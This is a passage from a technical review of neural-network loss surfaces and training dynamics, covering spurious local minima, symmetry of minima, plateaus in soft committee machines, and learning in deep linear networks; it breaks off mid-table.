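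*Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (Lu and Kawaguchi, 2017) gives a simpler proof that needs fewer assumptions about the data. It treats the product of all the weight matrices as a single matrix, whose rank cannot exceed the width of the narrowest layer. If the product has this maximal rank, small changes to the individual layers can produce any small change to the product that the rank limit permits. A local minimum of the deep network is then also a local minimum over the possible product matrices, and every local minimum over those matrices is global. If the rank is lower, a small change to the weights can give another local minimum with the same loss and maximal rank, so the same argument applies. For squared loss, *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) removes the conditions on the data altogether. For any other convex differentiable loss, it proves that a deep linear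 network can have a poor local minimum only if a linear network with two layers of weights also has one.

### Piecewise linear units

On any single input, a ReLU network acts like a linear network with some paths switched off. Kawaguchi uses this to extend the theorem to ReLU networks, but only by assuming that the paths switch on and off at random, independently of the inputs and weights, and averaging the output over this randomness, which gives a linear network. Kawaguchi acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic. In a real ReLU network, the inputs and weights determine which units are active, so we can learn little about such networks from this result.

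*No Bad Local Minima* (Soudry and Carmon, 2016) analyzes networks with squared loss, one output and a hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative sums by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. At a local minimum where the loss is differentiable, the gradient is zero, which gives one linear equation in the errors for each incoming weight. If there are at least as many independent equations as training examples, all the errors must be zero. Soudry and Carmon make the equations independent by multiplying each unit's output on each example by a random factor, a form of noise similar to dropout. They prove that with this noise and at least as many incoming weights as examples, for almost every data set, the loss has no poor local minima at points where it is differentiable.

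Without the noise, the equations can fail to be independent. Take the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLU units fit them exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But consider

f(x) = ⅙·ReLU(x + 2) + ⅙·ReLU(2 − x).

Both units are active on all three inputs, and the output is always ⅔. Both stay active after any small change to the weights, so the network remains linear on these inputs. No linear function has a lower squared error here than the constant ⅔, so the network is at a poor local minimum, with a loss of 1/9. It has four incoming weights, counting biases, and only three examples, but only two of the four equations are independent. Adding more units that are active on all three inputs would not help.

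Ding and colleagues prove a general version for networks of any depth whose hidden layers are all wider than the input layer. Such a network has a poor local minimum if it can fit the data perfectly, the data do not lie exactly on a linear function, and the activation function is linear on some interval, however short. Training may not reach that minimum. In the example, both biases are 2, whereas a network that starts with biases near zero has units that are inactive on some inputs.

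### Wide networks with smooth units

Ding and colleagues had expected smooth activation functions to rule out poor minima in wide networks. They proved this for one or two training examples, under suitable conditions on the activation function. The proof failed for three examples, and while trying to repair it, they found a counterexample. The counterexample also refuted a well-known earlier theorem that a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units has no poor minima if it has at least as many hidden units as training examples.

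Ding and colleagues set the weights so that, to second order, small changes to them can alter the outputs only by a constant, in proportion to an input, or in proportion to a product of two inputs. They then choose the targets so that none of these alterations reduces the error. The construction works for almost any inputs and at any depth and width, as long as the last hidden layer has at least two units. The number of examples must exceed d²/2 + 3d/2, where d is the number of inputs, so ten inputs require at least 66 examples. Ding and colleagues regard this as a weak restriction, but it excludes some standard tasks. MNIST images have 784 pixels, which would require more than 308,504 examples, and the training set has 60,000.

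A more serious limitation is that the targets have to be chosen to suit the inputs, and random targets would do so with probability zero. Ding and colleagues removed this limitation for networks with one input and a single hidden layer that has at least as many sigmoid units as there are training examples. They showed that poor local minima exist in these networks for a set of targets with positive volume.

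These theorems show that the absence of poor minima cannot be the general reason why wide networks are easy to train. Ding and colleagues point out that the theorems do not show that wide networks are hard to train. Earlier proofs that such networks have no bad basins still stand. A bad basin is a region from which every path to a lower loss first goes uphill. A poor minimum in such a network can be part of a flat region from which a path leads to a lower loss without going uphill, like the stretches of minima on the lines of copied units.

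### The dispute over exclusive-or

Training can also appear to find a poor minimum where none exists, as happened with exclusive-or. Hamey proved in *XOR has no local minima* that the network has no such minima, by looking for trajectories along which training could escape from the supposed ones. *The Error Surface of the Simplest XOR Network* (1996) proves the same for an even smaller network, with one hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output. All its critical points are either minima with zero error or saddles, and the saddles occupy zero volume in weight space.

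As the weights grow towards the supposed minima at infinity, sigmoid units saturate, meaning that their outputs approach 0 or 1 and hardly respond to further changes. In numerical calculations, saturation can easily look like a critical point. For a weighted sum of 40, the slope of the logistic function is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. In double-precision arithmetic, the unit's output rounds to exactly 1, and the usual formula for the slope, output × (1 − output), gives exactly zero. Gradient descent then stops even though the true slope is not zero.

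In *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, Coetzee and Stonick traced curves from one critical point to the next and found a huge number of critical points even in small networks, with far more saddles than local minima. The number of local minima also depends on the exact loss. In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) added a penalty on large weights and found many local minima, although fewer as the penalty increased. Such a penalty raises the loss as the weights grow, so a descent that would otherwise head towards infinite weights can end at a finite minimum.

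### ReLU students of orthogonal teachers

In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) avoided this kind of mistake by combining training with a computer-assisted proof. Their teacher is a sum of k ReLU units whose incoming weights are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The student is a sum of n ReLU units, and only its incoming weights are trained. Neither network has biases, and all outgoing weights are 1. The loss is the exact average over normally distributed inputs rather than over a finite sample.

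They ran gradient descent until the gradient was almost zero, then computed rigorous bounds on the gradient, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the third derivatives. If the gradient is small enough compared with the curvature, and the curvature cannot change too quickly nearby, a true local minimum must lie within a small distance, which was below 0.000002 in every case they verified. They used this method to prove that poor minima exist for n = k at every size from 6 to 20, and for several students with one extra unit.

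They also measured how often training ended in these minima, using 1,000 random starts for each combination of k and n up to 20:

| Teacher units | Student with equal width | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | 0% |

With 20 units in each network, 94 per cent of the runs failed. So training often reaches these minima, but the failures disappeared with two extra units. The column for one extra unit shows failures rising with the size of the teacher, which suggests that larger teachers may need more than two extra units. Safran and Shamir did not test students with more than 20 units.

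The minima are poor only in a relative sense. Their average loss was between 0.02 and 0.033 for students as wide as the teacher, and between 0.016 and 0.038 for students with one extra unit. For a teacher with 20 units, a student that always output the target's average would have a loss of about 3.4, so a student stuck at 0.033 still accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation in the target.

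### The symmetry of these minima

Three of the 1,000 students with six units got stuck at the same minimum, apart from the order of the units. Each of the teacher's units responds to only one of the six inputs, with a weight of +1. Five of the student's units nearly match five of the teacher's. Each has a weight of 0.9867 on its own input, −0.0504 on each of the other four matched inputs and 0.3080 on the sixth. The student's remaining unit has a weight of −0.6015 on the sixth input and 0.2245 on each of the others. The five matched units partly make up for this unit, whose weight on the sixth input has the wrong sign.

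Only five different numbers appear among the 36 weights. Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, trace this to a second symmetry besides the freedom to reorder hidden units. Reordering the inputs does not change the loss either, because the inputs all have the same distribution and the teacher treats them alike. At the correct solution, reordering the six inputs and the six units in the same way leaves every weight unchanged, which gives 6! = 720 symmetries. At the poor minimum, this works only for the five matched units and their inputs, which leaves 5! = 120. No larger group of symmetries lies between these 120 and the full 720, so in this sense the minimum has lost as little symmetry as possible.

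Arjevani and Field found similar patterns with other activation functions, with a few more layers, and with inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They did not find these patterns with inputs drawn between 0 and 2, so the patterns depend on the data as well as the architecture.

The remaining symmetry makes the curvature at these minima computable. If a symmetry of the minimum turns one direction into another, the loss must curve equally in both, so many eigenvalues of the Hessian coincide. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, derive only six distinct eigenvalues at the global minimum, however many units there are. With 100 inputs and 100 units, the Hessian has 10,000 rows and columns, and two values account for 9,800 of its 10,000 eigenvalues: ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, and ¼ + 1/(2π), or about 0.41. Their "type II" minima, the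 family that includes the six-unit example, have twelve distinct eigenvalues, while "type A" minima, which keep the full symmetry of the teacher, have seven.

In large networks, the eigenvalues at type A minima are nearly indistinguishable from those at the global minimum, so one cannot tell from curvature alone whether training has reached a good minimum. Type A minima exist, but stochastic gradient descent rarely ends at them from standard random starts, while it often ends at type II minima. Arjevani and Field could not explain the difference, though they note that as the network grows, the loss shrinks towards zero at type II minima but approaches about 0.18 at type A.

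The same method can show how a saddle becomes a minimum. Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, write the eigenvalues as functions of the number of inputs and let that number vary continuously. For some families of critical points, the last negative eigenvalue becomes positive at a fractional number of inputs, so the point changes from a saddle to a poor minimum between one whole number of inputs and the next.

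### What one added unit does

Splitting one of the student's weight vectors, w, into two shorter ones, αw and (1 − α)w, adds a unit to a poor minimum. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, prove that if the student has no more units than the teacher and the lengths of its weight vectors add up to at most k, every poor minimum has at least one unit that gives a saddle when split, for every α between 0 and 1. They did not prove that poor minima always satisfy the condition on the lengths, so they ran gradient descent at least 500 times for each size from 6 to 100 units. Every minimum they found satisfied it, and splitting any unit of a poor minimum gave a saddle.

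The solution remains a global minimum however its units are split, but the loss around it changes. With equal widths, the loss curves upward in every direction around the solution. With even one extra unit, almost every solution has points arbitrarily close to it where the loss curves downward in some direction. The extra unit therefore helps by opening ways out of poor minima rather than by making the loss near the solution more convex.

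Splitting accounts only for minima inherited from the narrower network, and a wider network could have new ones. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2022) addresses this by following whole families of minima as the student gets wider. Adding one unit turns all the fully symmetric minima into saddles. In the limit of many inputs, the new negative eigenvalue is ¼ − (1 + √5)/(4π), or about −0.0075, which is so close to zero that a plateau can replace the poor minimum. Under gradient flow, the distance from such a saddle would take about 1,800 time units to grow a millionfold, compared with 14 for an eigenvalue of −1.

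Type II minima exist for six or more inputs when the widths are equal and for eight or more inputs with one extra unit, but a second extra unit removes them all. This fits Safran and Shamir's experiments, in which the smallest failures occurred at these sizes and none occurred with two extra units. Arjevani and Field prove that removing minima with less symmetry can require more extra units than removing the fully symmetric ones.

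### A teacher for which extra width does not help

A little extra width does not remove poor minima for every teacher, although the orthogonal teachers might suggest that it does. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, using a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU units. The incoming weight vectors have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. Students of every width from three units up have a poor local minimum, even when their outgoing weights can also change. The proof, which the proof checker Lean verified, finds a minimum for a three-unit student, then splits one of its units into any number of units with the same direction.

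The criterion for copied units explains why splitting fails here. With two inputs and no bias, a ReLU unit's direction is a single angle, so two copies can separate in only one way. For the unit that is split, the loss curves upward as the copies separate. In the experiments with orthogonal teachers, copies of any unit could separate in at least one direction along which the loss curved downward.

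Extra units at these critical points need not add new directions. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, with two inputs and positive outgoing weights, the student's hidden units at a critical point have at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units. With a three-unit teacher, a 1,000-unit student therefore has an effective width of at most six at such a point.

A different change to the architecture, adding a skip connection, does remove the minima. The skip connection is a linear function of the input that goes straight to the output and has its own trainable weights. ReLU(z) equals ½|z| + ½z, so each hidden unit contributes a linear part and a part that is the same for z and −z. In an ordinary student, the same weights have to fit both parts of the teacher's function. The skip connection fits the linear part, so the hidden units only have to fit the other. Zimmermann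 and colleagues prove that if the teacher's outgoing weights are positive and its incoming weight vectors lie in one plane, a student with a skip connection that is at least as wide as the teacher has no poor minima with non-negative outgoing weights. They conjecture that the incoming vectors don't need to lie in a plane. Even where the theorem applies, they have not proved that gradient descent converges to the global minimum.

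## Exact solutions of training when hidden units must specialise

The proofs about the loss surface locate saddles, but they don't show whether training passes near them or how long it stays there. For one simple kind of network, theorists can calculate both. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) derives equations that follow a student network throughout its training on a teacher's outputs. The student's hidden units first become alike, and training stalls before each unit takes over a different part of the task.

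### The student, the teacher and their overlaps

The student has N inputs and K hidden units, and it computes

g(w₁·x) + g(w₂·x) + …,

with one term for each unit. The activation function g(z) = erf(z/√2) is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, similar to tanh but easier to average over random inputs. Saad and Solla fix all the outgoing weights at 1 and leave out biases, so training changes only the incoming weights wᵢ. Physicists call this network a soft committee machine, after an older model whose hidden units decide by majority vote. The teacher has the same form, with M hidden units and fixed incoming weights u₁, u₂ and so on.

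Each input is a list of N independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The student takes one gradient step per input, on half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. The step size is η/N, where η is the learning rate. Training uses each input only once, so the relevant loss is the average error on new inputs.

With 1,000 inputs and three hidden units, the student has 3,000 weights. Saad and Solla replace them with a few overlaps:

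- Qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ measures how closely two student units agree, and Qᵢᵢ is the squared length of one unit's weight vector.
- Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·uₙ measures how closely student unit i agrees with teacher unit n.

If the teacher also has three units, there are nine values of R and six different values of Q, so 15 numbers replace 3,000.

This works because an input affects the error only through the weighted sums hᵢ = wᵢ·x and tₙ = uₙ·x. When N is large, each sum adds up many small independent contributions, so the sums jointly follow a normal distribution with zero means and with the overlaps as covariances. (The overlaps among the teacher's units are constants.) The overlaps therefore determine the average error.

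They also determine how they themselves change. A gradient step adds (η/N)·δᵢ·x to wᵢ, where δᵢ is the teacher's output minus the student's, multiplied by the slope g′(hᵢ). This changes Rᵢₙ by (η/N)·δᵢ·tₙ, which again depends on the input only through the weighted sums. One step hardly moves an overlap, but N steps move it noticeably, and by then the randomness of single examples has averaged out. If α is the number of examples divided by N, the overlaps obey

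dRᵢₙ/dα = η·⟨δᵢtₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dα = η·⟨δᵢhₖ + δₖhᵢ⟩ + η²·⟨δᵢδₖ⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for an average over inputs. Saad and Solla worked out these averages as explicit formulas in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*. The equations are exact in the limit of infinitely many inputs. The η² term comes from the noise of training on single examples. It becomes negligible at small learning rates, and what remains is gradient flow.

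### The plateau with three units

Saad and Solla's main example has three student units and three teacher units. The teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. A student that always output zero would have a loss of 0.5. The actual student starts with nearly perpendicular weight vectors and soon reaches a state in which each of its units overlaps equally with every teacher unit.

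We can find this state by giving all the R's one value and all the Q's another. If the student and the teacher both have K units and the learning rate is small, the equations become

dR/dα = 2η/(π(1 + Q)) · [(1 + Q − KR²)/√(2(1 + Q) − R²) − KR/√(1 + 2Q)]

dQ/dα = 4η/(π(1 + Q)) · [KR/√(2(1 + Q) − R²) − KQ/√(1 + 2Q)].

Rosenow and Kühn, in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, set the same equations as an exercise, with an extra factor of 1/K because they scale the outputs differently. Both brackets are zero when Q = 1/(2K − 1) and R = 1/√(K(2K − 1)). For K = 3, this gives Q = 0.2 and R = 1/√15, or about 0.258. The two terms in the first bracket then both equal 0.655, and the two in the second both equal 0.507.

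At this point every student unit has the weight vector 0.258·(u₁ + u₂ + u₃), so the student has an effective width of one. Its loss is 0.0203, which is 96 per cent below the initial value, and the units must differ from one another to remove the remaining 4 per cent.

The point is also one of the copied solutions that Fukumizu and Amari described. The slope for an outgoing weight depends on the difference between two correlations, that of the unit's output with the teacher's total output and that of the unit's output with the student's. Both correlations equal (6/π)·arcsin(1/6), or about 0.320, so the slope is zero. The three units would be at a critical point even if their outgoing weights could change. They are equivalent to a one-unit solution whose outgoing weight of 3 is split equally among them.

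Saad and Solla then examined small departures from this point. One kind grows: a student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises by r, while its overlap with each of the other two falls by r/2. Each student unit favours a different teacher unit. The departure r grows exponentially, with a time constant of τ/η, where

τ = (π/2K)·(2K − 1)^(1/2)·(2K + 1)^(3/2).

For K = 3, τ is about 21.7, so the symmetric point is a strict saddle with a curvature of about −1/21.7, or −0.046, in the direction of escape.

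We can use this to estimate how long the plateau lasts. Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps between different vectors from the range 0 to 10⁻¹² and used a learning rate of 0.1, which makes the time constant 217. r must increase by a factor of 2.6 × 10¹¹ to grow from 10⁻¹² to about 0.26, the size of R itself. The natural logarithm of this factor is 26.3, so the plateau should last about 26.3 × 217, or 5,700, examples per input dimension. With 1,000 inputs, that is 5.7 million examples. The estimate ignores the approach to the saddle and assumes that growth keeps its initial rate until the end.

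Most of this length comes from the choice of starting overlaps. Two random vectors with norm about 1 in N dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√N, so a typical overlap of 10⁻¹² would require 10²⁴ inputs. With 1,000 inputs the overlap is about 0.03, so r needs to grow only eightfold. The same calculation then gives about 460 examples per input dimension.

### What lengthens or shortens the plateau

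The length of the plateau depends only logarithmically on the starting asymmetry, as at any strict saddle. *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (Yoshida and Okada, 2020) compares 100 random starts in a model with 10⁵ inputs and in one with 10⁷. Typical starting overlaps are ten times smaller in the larger model, which should lengthen its plateau by ln 10, or 2.3, time constants. The larger model's plateau was slightly longer, as expected.

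The length of the plateau is inversely proportional to the learning rate. Saad and Solla found that their curves for different learning rates agreed with this, and concluded that trapping is mainly a problem of small learning rates. But a higher rate also raises the loss on the plateau. The noise of single examples gives each student vector a random component outside the directions that the teacher uses, which increases its squared length by Δ. With three units, this raises the loss by about 0.81·Δ. Above a learning rate of roughly 5.4/K, or 1.8 for three units, the student can no longer settle at the correct solution.

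More hidden units make the plateau longer, since τ approaches 2πK in large networks. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) extends this to students with more units than the teacher. With outputs scaled to a comparable size, the plateau's length is proportional to the number of student units, while its height depends only on the teacher. Surplus units therefore delay specialisation in this model, although they helped Safran and Shamir's students avoid poor minima.

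The way the model scales the outputs affects what the surplus units do afterwards. In the scaled version, when the student has four units and the teacher has two, two student units end up imitating each teacher unit. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019), surplus sigmoidal (S-shaped) units instead behave as if they were imitating teacher units with zero weights. In ReLU students, all the units contribute to imitating the teacher.

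#### Similar teacher units

A student has more difficulty telling two teacher units apart if they are nearly the same. Inoue, Park and Okada (2003), in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, studied this with two units in each network and an angle κ between the teacher's weight vectors. The saddle lies midway between these vectors. Near it, the angle between the student's own vectors grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to sin²κ and to a factor that hardly depends on κ. For teacher vectors of length 1, their formula gives these time constants, each to be divided by the learning rate:

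| Angle between the teacher's vectors | Time constant |
|---|---|
| 90° | 15.2 |
| 60° | 21.4 |
| 30° | 65 |
| 10° | 541 |

The escape time thus grows roughly as 1/κ² for small angles. The plateaus that Inoue and colleagues measured in their solutions grew even more steeply, as about 1/κ³. They had expected an additional slowdown, because similar teacher units should also bring the student closer to the saddle before it turns away. Simulations of networks with 1,000 inputs and unrestricted random starts behaved much like the equations. Natural gradient descent, an optimiser that corrects for how strongly the output depends on each combination of weights, showed almost no plateau at any angle.

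Teacher units that differ in other ways can make specialisation easier. Saad and Solla found that when some teacher units matter more than others, the student leaves the symmetric state in several steps, learning the most important unit first. *The role of biases in on-line learning of two-layer networks* (West and Saad, 1998) gave the units trainable biases and found that the symmetric phase almost disappeared when the teacher's biases differed. The long plateau therefore depends partly on the teacher's units being interchangeable, as well as on the student's own symmetry.

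#### Small and uneven inputs

Yoshida and Okada asked why plateaus are prominent in theory but rarely seen in modern practice. They generalised Saad and Solla's equations to inputs whose variance differs between directions, and found that learning depends only on these variances, which are the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix. They then solved the equations for two student and two teacher units.

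If the variance is the same in every direction, smaller inputs make the plateau longer and lower. The fixed point is simple enough to calculate for any variance s. At small learning rates, the time constant is (π/4)·(s + 2)^(1/2)·(3s + 2)^(3/2)/s³, again divided by the learning rate. The table uses the average variances that Yoshida and Okada report for two real data sets: 15.9 for IRIS, which has four measurements per flower, and 0.112 for the MNIST digit images.

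| Input variance | Loss on the plateau | As a share of the loss at zero output | Time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9 | 0.156 | 20% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.0116 | 3.5% | 15.2 |
| 0.112 | 0.00008 | 0.13% | 2,900 |

Small inputs keep each unit on the nearly straight middle part of its S-curve. The sum of the units is then almost a linear function that depends only on the sum of their weight vectors, so specialising reduces the error very little and the gradient separating the units is weak. Small inputs also slow learning overall, but the learning time in a linear network grows only as 1/s, whereas the time constant for separation grows as 1/s³ when s is small.

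Yoshida and Okada therefore suggest that networks trained on MNIST may be on a very long plateau that is too low to notice. If so, the units may not have specialised even when no plateau is visible, but their symmetry adds very little to the network's error. The figures in the table apply to inputs that vary equally in all directions, unlike real images. When Yoshida and Okada kept the average variance at 1 but gave half the directions a higher variance than the other half, the plateau became shorter as the difference between the two variances grew.

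### How much data specialisation requires

Saad and Solla's student has an unlimited supply of examples. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr worked out how many examples a fixed training set needs before specialised units fit the data better than unspecialised ones by enough to matter. They studied the same networks, but held every weight vector at a fixed length.

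They used a method from statistical physics that treats training as a noisy search. After a long time, the probability of finding the network at a given setting of its weights is proportional to exp(−βE), where E is the total error on the training set and 1/β, the "temperature", is the strength of the noise. Far more settings leave the units unspecialised than specialised, so with little data the search nearly always ends at an unspecialised one. Unspecialised settings have higher error, and each additional example increases the penalty for it. The free energy measures the balance between error and number of settings, and the search is most likely to end in states where it is lowest.

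Biehl and colleagues solved the case of very strong noise. The size of the training set then enters only through β times the number of examples per weight. With two hidden units, specialisation begins at a scaled size of 23.7 and increases gradually from zero. With three or more, it appears abruptly. A network with five units goes through several stages:

- From 44.3, a specialised state is stable, but the unspecialised state still has the lower free energy.
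- From 46.6, the specialised state has the lower free energy.
- Until 62.8, the unspecialised state remains stable, so a search that starts there can stay for a long time.

In very large networks, the specialised state becomes favourable when the amount of data reaches 69.1, but the unspecialised state remains stable up to about 12.6·K. For a network with 100 units, the second threshold is 18 times the first. Two units are a special case because swapping a student unit's overlaps with its "own" teacher unit and the other one gives an equivalent state, which isn't true with three or more units.

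Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis and compared the results with those for ReLU units:

| Hidden units | Sigmoidal units | ReLU units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | gradual, from 23.7 | gradual, from 6.1 |
| 5 | abrupt, at 46.6 | gradual |
| 10 | abrupt | gradual, from 6.2 |
| very many | abrupt, at 69.1 | gradual, from 6.28 |

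The scale depends on how large the units' outputs are, so the lower numbers for ReLU are not evidence that ReLU networks need less data. The more important difference is that the ReLU transition is gradual rather than abrupt. At the critical size, two specialised states replace the unspecialised one, so training cannot get stuck in the unspecialised state beyond that size.

In one of these ReLU states, each student unit matches a teacher unit, and in the other, each student unit points away from its teacher unit. The second state still has a low error because a teacher unit's output, ReLU(z), equals ReLU(−z) + z. The reversed student unit supplies ReLU(−z), and the remaining student units, each weakly aligned with the teacher unit, together supply z. In the limit of infinitely many hidden units, the two states have the same error. The six-unit minimum that Safran and Shamir found also has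 a reversed unit.

Sigmoidal units have no such linear part, and their poor states continue to perform poorly. Oostwal and colleagues also corrected the account of the five-unit sigmoidal network beyond 62.8. Another state replaces the unspecialised one, which does not simply disappear. In the new state, each student unit overlaps slightly less with one teacher unit than with the others, and this state remains stable however large the training set becomes. With unlimited data, the error outweighs everything else in the free energy, so this suggests that the error itself has a poor local minimum when the weight vectors have a fixed length. In Saad and Solla's analysis, which let the lengths change, the symmetric point was a saddle.

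Oostwal and colleagues checked the predictions with simulated searches in networks with 50 inputs and four hidden units, at a much lower temperature. They found both competing states for each type of unit. But they started each run slightly biased toward one state or the other, so the simulations confirm that the states exist but don't measure how often an ordinary random start leads to each.

#### From equilibrium to gradient descent

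Few people train networks by running a noisy search to equilibrium, so Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik (1998), in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft–Committee Machines*, tested whether the theory also describes stochastic gradient descent. They first extended the calculation for large sigmoidal networks to any temperature, using the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials for averaging over random training sets. They found that the transition is still abrupt. Without noise, the network jumps straight to perfect performance once there are as many examples as weights. But the unspecialised state remains stable for every size of training set, so training may not reach the solution even when there is enough data to determine it.

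They then trained networks with 150 inputs and ten hidden units on 7,500 examples, or five per weight, drawing repeatedly from this fixed set. Whenever training reached a plateau, they recorded the errors on the training set and on new inputs. For learning rates up to about 2, most pairs of errors lay close to the curves that the theory predicts for unspecialised and specialised states. At higher rates, the error on new inputs could be well above the prediction. The theory thus describes the plateaus of gradient descent, but Ahr and colleagues caution that it does not predict how large a training set gradient descent needs to succeed, because stability depends on the training method.

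A recent calculation does the same for ReLU units. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, find that the transition is gradual at every temperature. In a large network, specialisation begins when the number of examples per weight reaches

2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

For β = 10 this is 1.2 examples per weight, and without noise it falls to 0.57, so noise-free ReLU units can begin to specialise with fewer examples than weights. Up to the threshold, the error stays at ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.091. Above it, the error at first falls in proportion to the additional data. The calculation assumes that all student units are in equivalent positions, which excludes networks where some units have specialised and others have not. It also does not cover how long training takes.

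### Two nearly identical units in any network

The plateau in Saad and Solla's model is a special case of slow movement near points where hidden units coincide. Amari, Wei, Cousseau and others have studied this slowdown without assuming a particular distribution of inputs or fixed outgoing weights. On one of Fukumizu and Amari's lines, separating the incoming weights of two copied units by a small difference d changes the output, and therefore the loss, only in proportion to d².

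The slope of the loss along d is therefore proportional to d, so d grows or shrinks exponentially. The division of outgoing weight between the units changes at a rate proportional to d². When d is ten times smaller, it changes ten times more slowly, and the division changes a hundred times more slowly. The division stays almost constant while d changes, and it determines whether d grows or shrinks.

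If the division lies on a stretch of the line that consists of minima, d shrinks and the division stops changing before it can leave the stretch. Training then ends on the line from a whole region of starting points, even though other parts of the line repel it. Yoshida and Okada describe such a set as a Milnor attractor, which attracts a positive volume of starting points, though some points close to it may still escape. Saad and Solla fix the outgoing weights, which keeps all the shares equal, so their student can only move around the midpoint of the line and never drifts along it.

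*Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) relates this slowness to a general problem in statistics. When two units coincide, the way they divide their outgoing weight cannot be determined from any amount of data, because it does not affect the output. The same problem arises in fitting a mixture of two bell curves to data when the curves coincide. If the curves have weights v and 1 − v and their centres are a distance d apart, the leading effect of the separation on the overall distribution has size ½·v(1 − v)·d². With v = 0.3 and d = 0.1, this is 0.00105, and halving the distance divides it by four. The paper calls the settings where units or curves coincide singularities. It shows that they affect training even when the correct solution lies elsewhere, because the weights move away from them very slowly.

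In *Dynamics of learning in multilayer perceptrons near singularities*, Cousseau, Ozeki and Amari analyse the case in which the teacher lies at a singularity, so that the student has more units than the task needs. Two student units may then have to imitate one teacher unit. At the correct solution, the difference d between their weights is zero. Near it, the output error is proportional to d², so the loss is proportional to d⁴ and its slope to d³. Under gradient flow, d then shrinks only as 1/√t, where t is the training time, and the loss falls as 1/t². Training ten times longer therefore divides the loss by 100, whereas near an ordinary minimum the loss falls exponentially. This slowdown matters much less than a plateau before specialisation because it comes at the end of training, when the loss is already small.

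### What the solvable models leave out

All the exact results above concern networks with one hidden layer and one output, mostly with random inputs that have no structure beyond their variance. Yoshida and Okada cite earlier work that found milder plateaus in networks with several outputs. This is consistent with Fukumizu and colleagues' proof that having several outputs turns many stretches of minima into saddles.

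Saad and Solla's derivation requires that each example be used only once. If training reuses examples, the student's weights come to depend on them, and its weighted sums on those examples no longer follow a normal distribution. Coolen and Saad (2000) show in *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets* that this happens when the number of examples is proportional to the number of inputs. The few overlaps are then not enough to describe training, and a much more complicated theory is needed. The equilibrium calculations apply to fixed training sets, but they do not predict how long training takes.

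The models also assume far fewer hidden units than inputs, unlike many modern networks. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025) removed this restriction for ReLU units at high temperature by describing the network with three averaged overlaps, however many hidden units it has. With 10¹² inputs and a million teacher units, specialisation still began at a scaled training-set size of about 2π even when the student had as many hidden units as inputs, though a student this wide had lower error before that point.

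Widening the teacher made a much greater difference. When the student and teacher were equally wide, with a tenth or half as many teacher units as inputs, the error fell smoothly as the training set grew, and there was no critical size. With as many teacher units as inputs, the error dropped at once to a low value and then stayed the same for any amount of data. The sharp onset of specialisation may therefore be limited to tasks that a few hidden units can describe. The method is approximate and becomes inaccurate once units have specialised strongly, but it is reliable around the transition in the narrow networks where Afanah and Rosenow could compare it with earlier results.

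## Analyses of training from small weights, which passes one saddle after another

The plateau of the soft committee machine comes after its units have learned what they have in common. A network whose weights all start close to zero has an earlier plateau, because it starts near the saddle at the origin of weight space, where it outputs zero for every input. It may pass several more saddles before training ends, which makes the loss curve look like a staircase, with flat stretches between sudden drops. For linear networks, a short calculation gives the height and timing of every step.

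### Learning strong directions first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014) solved this case in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. Take again a linear target that multiplies three perpendicular input directions by 3, 2 and 1, with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. A linear network with three or more hidden units can reproduce all three. For one direction of strength s, let b be the incoming weight along it and a the outgoing weight that passes it on, so that the network multiplies the direction by ab. The general equations that Zhang and colleagues give for gradient flow in linear layers then reduce to

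da/dt = (s − ab)·b

db/dt = (s − ab)·a.

These equations keep a² − b² constant, so weights that start equal stay equal. If they do, the product c = ab, which is the strength learned so far, obeys

dc/dt = 2c(s − c).

While c is small, it grows as e^(2st), but the loss hardly changes because c is still close to zero. Growth slows as c approaches s. c therefore follows an S-shaped curve that reaches half its final height at time ln(s/c₀ − 1)/(2s), where c₀ is the starting value.

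| Strength s | Halfway time from c₀ = 10⁻⁶ | Halfway time from c₀ = 10⁻¹² | Time to rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
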